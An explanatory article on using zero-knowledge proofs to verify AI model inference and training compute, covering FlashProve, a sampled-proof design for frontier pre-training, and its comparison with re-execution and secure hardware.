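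For the simpler problem of model swapping, sampling works well against large-scale fraud. If a provider with a billion requests a day used the wrong model for 1% of them, checking one request in 100,000 would catch about 100 false answers a day. But if it used the wrong model for only 100 requests from one customer, it would have a 99.9% chance of escaping detection. An auditor could avoid this risk by asking for a proof of every answer in its test. FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one H100 to prove the answers to 1,000 questions of the maximum length.

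### Proofs of false statements

These calculations also assume that the software rejects every false statement. A common reason it might not is a missing constraint, meaning the programmer left out one of the equations or conditions that the hidden values must satisfy.

ZkAudit's rounding rule, for example, rounds 19/10 to 2 using the equation 48 = 20 × 2 + r, where r must be at least 0 and less than 20. If the programmer forgot to enforce these limits, a cheat could claim that 19/10 rounds to 100 and set r to −1,952, because 20 × 100 − 1,952 is also 48. In a neural network, the cheat could use this to replace the result of a division with any number.

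Such a mistake is hard to notice. An honest prover always supplies the right r, so every ordinary test passes. The verifier also can't see that one of the values is absurd, because they are hidden. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 141 vulnerabilities in real SNARK software and found that missing constraints were the most common fault in the equations. Experienced teams make mistakes too. In April 2026, the security company Trail of Bits defeated a zero-knowledge proof Google had published by exploiting errors in the software rather than a weakness in the underlying mathematics.

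FlashProve's developers had another reason to worry, because Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work. According to 杨, Claude wrote code and papers and reviewed the results. Constantin reports that the team found Claude's choices hard to audit, so they had the main security guarantees written as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The Lean files take up nearly 400 MB, about 95% of the published repository.

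Two programs can check FlashProve's proofs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier has no such guarantee, but it gave the same answer as the Lean one on every test proof. Since tests can miss a malicious input, a regulator might use the C++ verifier for routine checks and the Lean one when a lot depends on the result.

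Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. If the formal description of the model left out a layer, Lean would still accept a valid proof about the incomplete model. As Pogorelec explains, FlashProve exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the repository includes a visual tool to help.

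No part of the prover has been formally verified. This is a bigger risk for the developer than for the auditor, because a sound verifier rejects false statements no matter what program produced the proof. But if a bug made the prover leave out the random numbers that hide the weights, its proofs could still pass every check while leaking information about the model.

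## Could proofs verify how a frontier model was trained and how much compute it used?

Some laws classify AI models by how much computation was used to train them. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. A rival government would be unlikely to accept such reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't check that others are doing the same.

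Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each training token. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. To understate its compute, a developer would have to hide part of the model or part of the training. A proof of training could in principle rule out both by showing that the committed weights result from running a stated procedure on committed data.

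### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Inference needs only a forward pass, from input to output. A training step adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then an optimiser update, which changes the weights accordingly. For each matrix product C = AB in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more, one for A and one for B. The optimiser often needs a division and a square root for every weight.

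The weights also change at every training step. FlashProve can use one commitment to the weights for millions of requests, but a proof of training has to cover each update to the weights, perhaps a million in all.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves a whole training run. It proves each step and combines that proof with the proof of all earlier steps. The final proof is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run. But for an image network with 10 million parameters, each step of 16 images took 22 minutes to prove, so a million steps would take about 42 years.

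*zkDL* (2023) had already reported a shorter proving time, less than a second per step, for another network with over 10 million parameters, using 64 images per step. At that rate, proving a million steps would take under 12 days. The two networks differ, so the times aren't directly comparable.

For language models, researchers have started with LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB GPU only because VeriLoRA handles one layer at a time.

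Balan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that proofs of training had become feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models". Proving how a frontier model was trained still looks impractical. Yonadav Shavit, who proposed a system for monitoring training compute in 2023, doubted that such proofs could handle long training runs on models with billions of parameters. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion. With VeriLoRA's overhead of 1,000 times, it would still cost $100 billion, and full training may well be harder to prove than LoRA fine-tuning.

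### The floating-point problem

The arithmetic inside a proof is exact, but GPUs round their results, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a common 16-bit format called BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the GPU adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise 32-bit format, where the same thing happens with smaller rounding errors.

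This breaks Freivalds' test, because A(Br) and Cr add up the same products in different orders. Rounding can make the two results differ even when the GPU calculated C correctly, so the verifier would reject work that was done honestly.

Earlier systems, such as ZkAudit, avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers. This works if the developer trains the model in whole numbers. Frontier developers train in floating point, so a whole-number proof would describe a different computation from the one that produced the model.

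The verifier could instead accept small differences, but then a cheat could hide changes within the tolerance. In 2025, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues published a version of sumcheck for approximate computations, which may eventually help. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see two obstacles: keeping the commitments secure when values are only approximately right, and making the tolerance tight enough to tell rounding from cheating.

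Developers could also remove the rounding problem from matrix products by training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit totals, though no one has pre-trained a frontier model entirely that way. Xia and colleagues include number formats that suit proofs in their research agenda. If every intermediate result stays below the proof system's prime modulus, a GPU's ordinary integer hardware can calculate the values the proof needs.

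### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and two cryptographers at Sorbonne University argue that proofs of training have poor prospects when they try to cover the entire run. In their design, the developer records the run as it happens and proves only randomly chosen parts of it. The design covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

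1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification. The specification lists every layer, the number formats, the order in which the GPUs add numbers and the rule for choosing each batch of data. The developer also declares a cap on total FLOP.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves it, which ties the specification to a computation that really took place.
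3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The developer publishes these in a chain of hashes, so it can't change or reorder them later.
4. Devices on the cables between machines, called network taps, independently hash the data that passes through. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
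5. Once the record is final, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and values the developer must prove.
6. The developer reloads the weights for each chosen step, runs the step again and gives the results to a zkVM. The zkVM checks them against the published roots and the taps' hashes, and recalculates the chosen values.
7. Each step's proof also adds that step's FLOP to a running total and checks that the total is still below the cap.

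The zkVM recalculates each chosen value exactly as the GPU did, with the same rounding and order of operations. This takes about 90 equations for each multiply-add step. For one typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, checking 4,605 entries takes about 7 × 10⁹ equations, compared with about 5 × 10¹³ for all 33.5 million.

Unlike ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT, the design hides most of the model's architecture from the auditor. The same public checking program works for any model and reads the specification as a private input, so the auditor sees only a hash of the specification. The auditor can still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

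### What the samples would catch

If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 random entries will miss every error with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. This probability applies only to the one matrix the auditor has chosen to check. If only one of its 33.5 million entries is wrong, the auditor will find it about once in 7,300 attempts.

The auditor also has to pick a step that is wrong. Suppose it checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps at random. The chance of missing every wrong step is about 0.004% if 1,000 are wrong, but 99% if only one is.

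One false step may be enough for a serious fraud. A developer could secretly train a better model elsewhere, swap its weights into the declared run at a single step, and then continue honestly. Baker and colleagues describe attacks that join parts of different training runs in this way, and suggest checking every part of the run with tests that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single well-chosen false step would probably go undetected. Proving every step, as Kaizen does, would prevent this, but it would bring back much of the computation that sampling avoids.

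Hiding extra computing inside the declared run is harder, because it leaves traces throughout the run:

- If the model has wider layers than declared, its weights won't fit the Merkle tree that the specification describes.
- If it has more layers, the gradients won't match and the taps will see extra traffic.
- If the developer trains on twice the declared data, half the steps will use examples outside the committed dataset. Seven random checks would all miss this with probability 1/128.
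- If the developer runs more steps than it declares, the taps will count more exchanges between machines than the record contains.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs for an audit of compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The audit relies on these checks because the running total comes from the specification and doesn't measure what the chips did.

### Estimates and open problems

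Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Nobody has built the full system, so these figures are untested.

Most of the 2 to 10% comes from making training deterministic. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order their threads finish, so repeating a step can give slightly different results, and a developer couldn't reproduce its own record. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs, forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%, with larger slowdowns for longer texts.

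That test split the model across GPUs in a way that suits fixed-order addition. Large runs often also split individual matrix products across the GPUs in one machine, and the available settings for making this deterministic reduce communication speed between those GPUs by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this slowdown. The taps can't record this traffic either, because it never leaves the machine.

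The proofs themselves would be cheap by comparison, at about $326,000 for a mix of small and large checks over a $100 million run. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. This assumes batches of 2,048 tokens and a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. A frontier run typically processes millions of tokens per step, and each weight's gradient adds up contributions from all of them. Proving a whole step could therefore cost much more, unless the auditor also samples among the tokens.

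Storage is another difficulty. Each copy of the weights takes up 810 GB, so keeping every copy from a run of 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. The estimate therefore assumes that the developer keeps only the copies from the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 TB. The auditor would have to issue its challenges before the developer deletes those copies. Alternatively, the developer could save occasional copies and recompute the steps between them exactly.

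The paper lists thirteen open problems. One is matching the bytes on the network cables to the numbers in the model, which is difficult because the standard communication software has no stable public format. Another is building an openly designed tap that can keep up with the traffic. Xia and colleagues found no published design for a programmable network card that commits to a model's data as it passes through. Faulty chips might also silently corrupt 100 to 1,000 values during such a run, and even one corrupted value looks the same as cheating.

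Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest problem, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Kaizen and zkDL have both proved backpropagation for models with about 10 million parameters, and VeriLoRA proves the backward pass through models with up to 13 billion, although it updates only a small add-on to the model. The paper's claim that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters is therefore wrong if taken literally. Elsewhere, the paper describes the gap more narrowly and fully as a proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, and that still seems to be missing.

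The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which sub-networks run, so the specification can't fix the computation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, so the developer can't commit to all of the data beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can add all three later, but frontier developers increasingly depend on them. A version that covers only pre-training would miss a growing part of the compute that regulators want to count.

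### Re-execution and secure hardware

An auditor can also check training by repeating parts of it. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, and the auditor reruns randomly chosen stretches on a "trusted cluster". The auditor supplies and secures the machines, while the developer guards the outside of the building and limits what information can leave.

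With secure hardware, the AI chips themselves keep the record. They run only approved system software, which signs certificates stating which code and data produced each result.

| Method | What it reveals | What it costs | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes, proofs and the declared cap | Slower training, expensive proofs and network taps | The cryptography, the proof software and the taps |
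| Re-execution | Little beyond the verdict, if the cluster stays secure | About as much computing as the repeated part, plus the cluster | The machines and the guards |
| Secure hardware | Signed certificates | Little extra computing, but possibly new chips | The chips' designers, manufacturers and security features |

Re-execution avoids most of the proving overhead and can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. But the developer has to bring its weights, data and code into a building that houses the other side's machines, where a leak could expose the whole model. Re-execution also shows only that the recorded steps produce the recorded results. A dishonest developer might submit code that copies finished weights out of the "training data" instead of learning them. Baker and colleagues list many possible defences, such as random initial weights and a random data order, but it is unclear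 which combination would be enough.

Secure hardware offers the most direct view of what a chip does but the weakest guarantee against a determined state. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after shipping the chip, so fixing one could mean replacing every affected chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival governments would also have to trust chips that the other side may have designed or made.

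For now, re-execution looks like the most practical of the three for a large training run, if both sides accept the trusted cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, but nobody has shown that they work at this scale.

### Undeclared computing

None of these methods can show that a developer has declared all of its computing. A proof covers only data that the prover has committed to, so a government could prove every step of one training run and carry out another in a hidden data centre without committing to any of its data.

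Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. The verifier has to check that the declared computing happened as described, that the resulting models meet the rules, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared computing, and that there are no large hidden ones. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest check. Better proofs would mostly help with the first two.

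In known data centres, network taps and power meters could help reveal undeclared work. The measurements are hard to interpret because an AI chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the task. A developer could therefore claim that a declared run was inefficient while using the spare capacity for something else.

Hidden data centres are an even harder problem. An H100 that averages 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate for training, performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months, so about 3,300 of them would reach the EU threshold in that time. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so a cheat would need to divert only around 0.2% of one year's supply.

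Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, though they would also have to find the chips already in use. Satellite images can help locate data centres, but a state could put one underground or inside another kind of building. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a secret project may need far fewer people.
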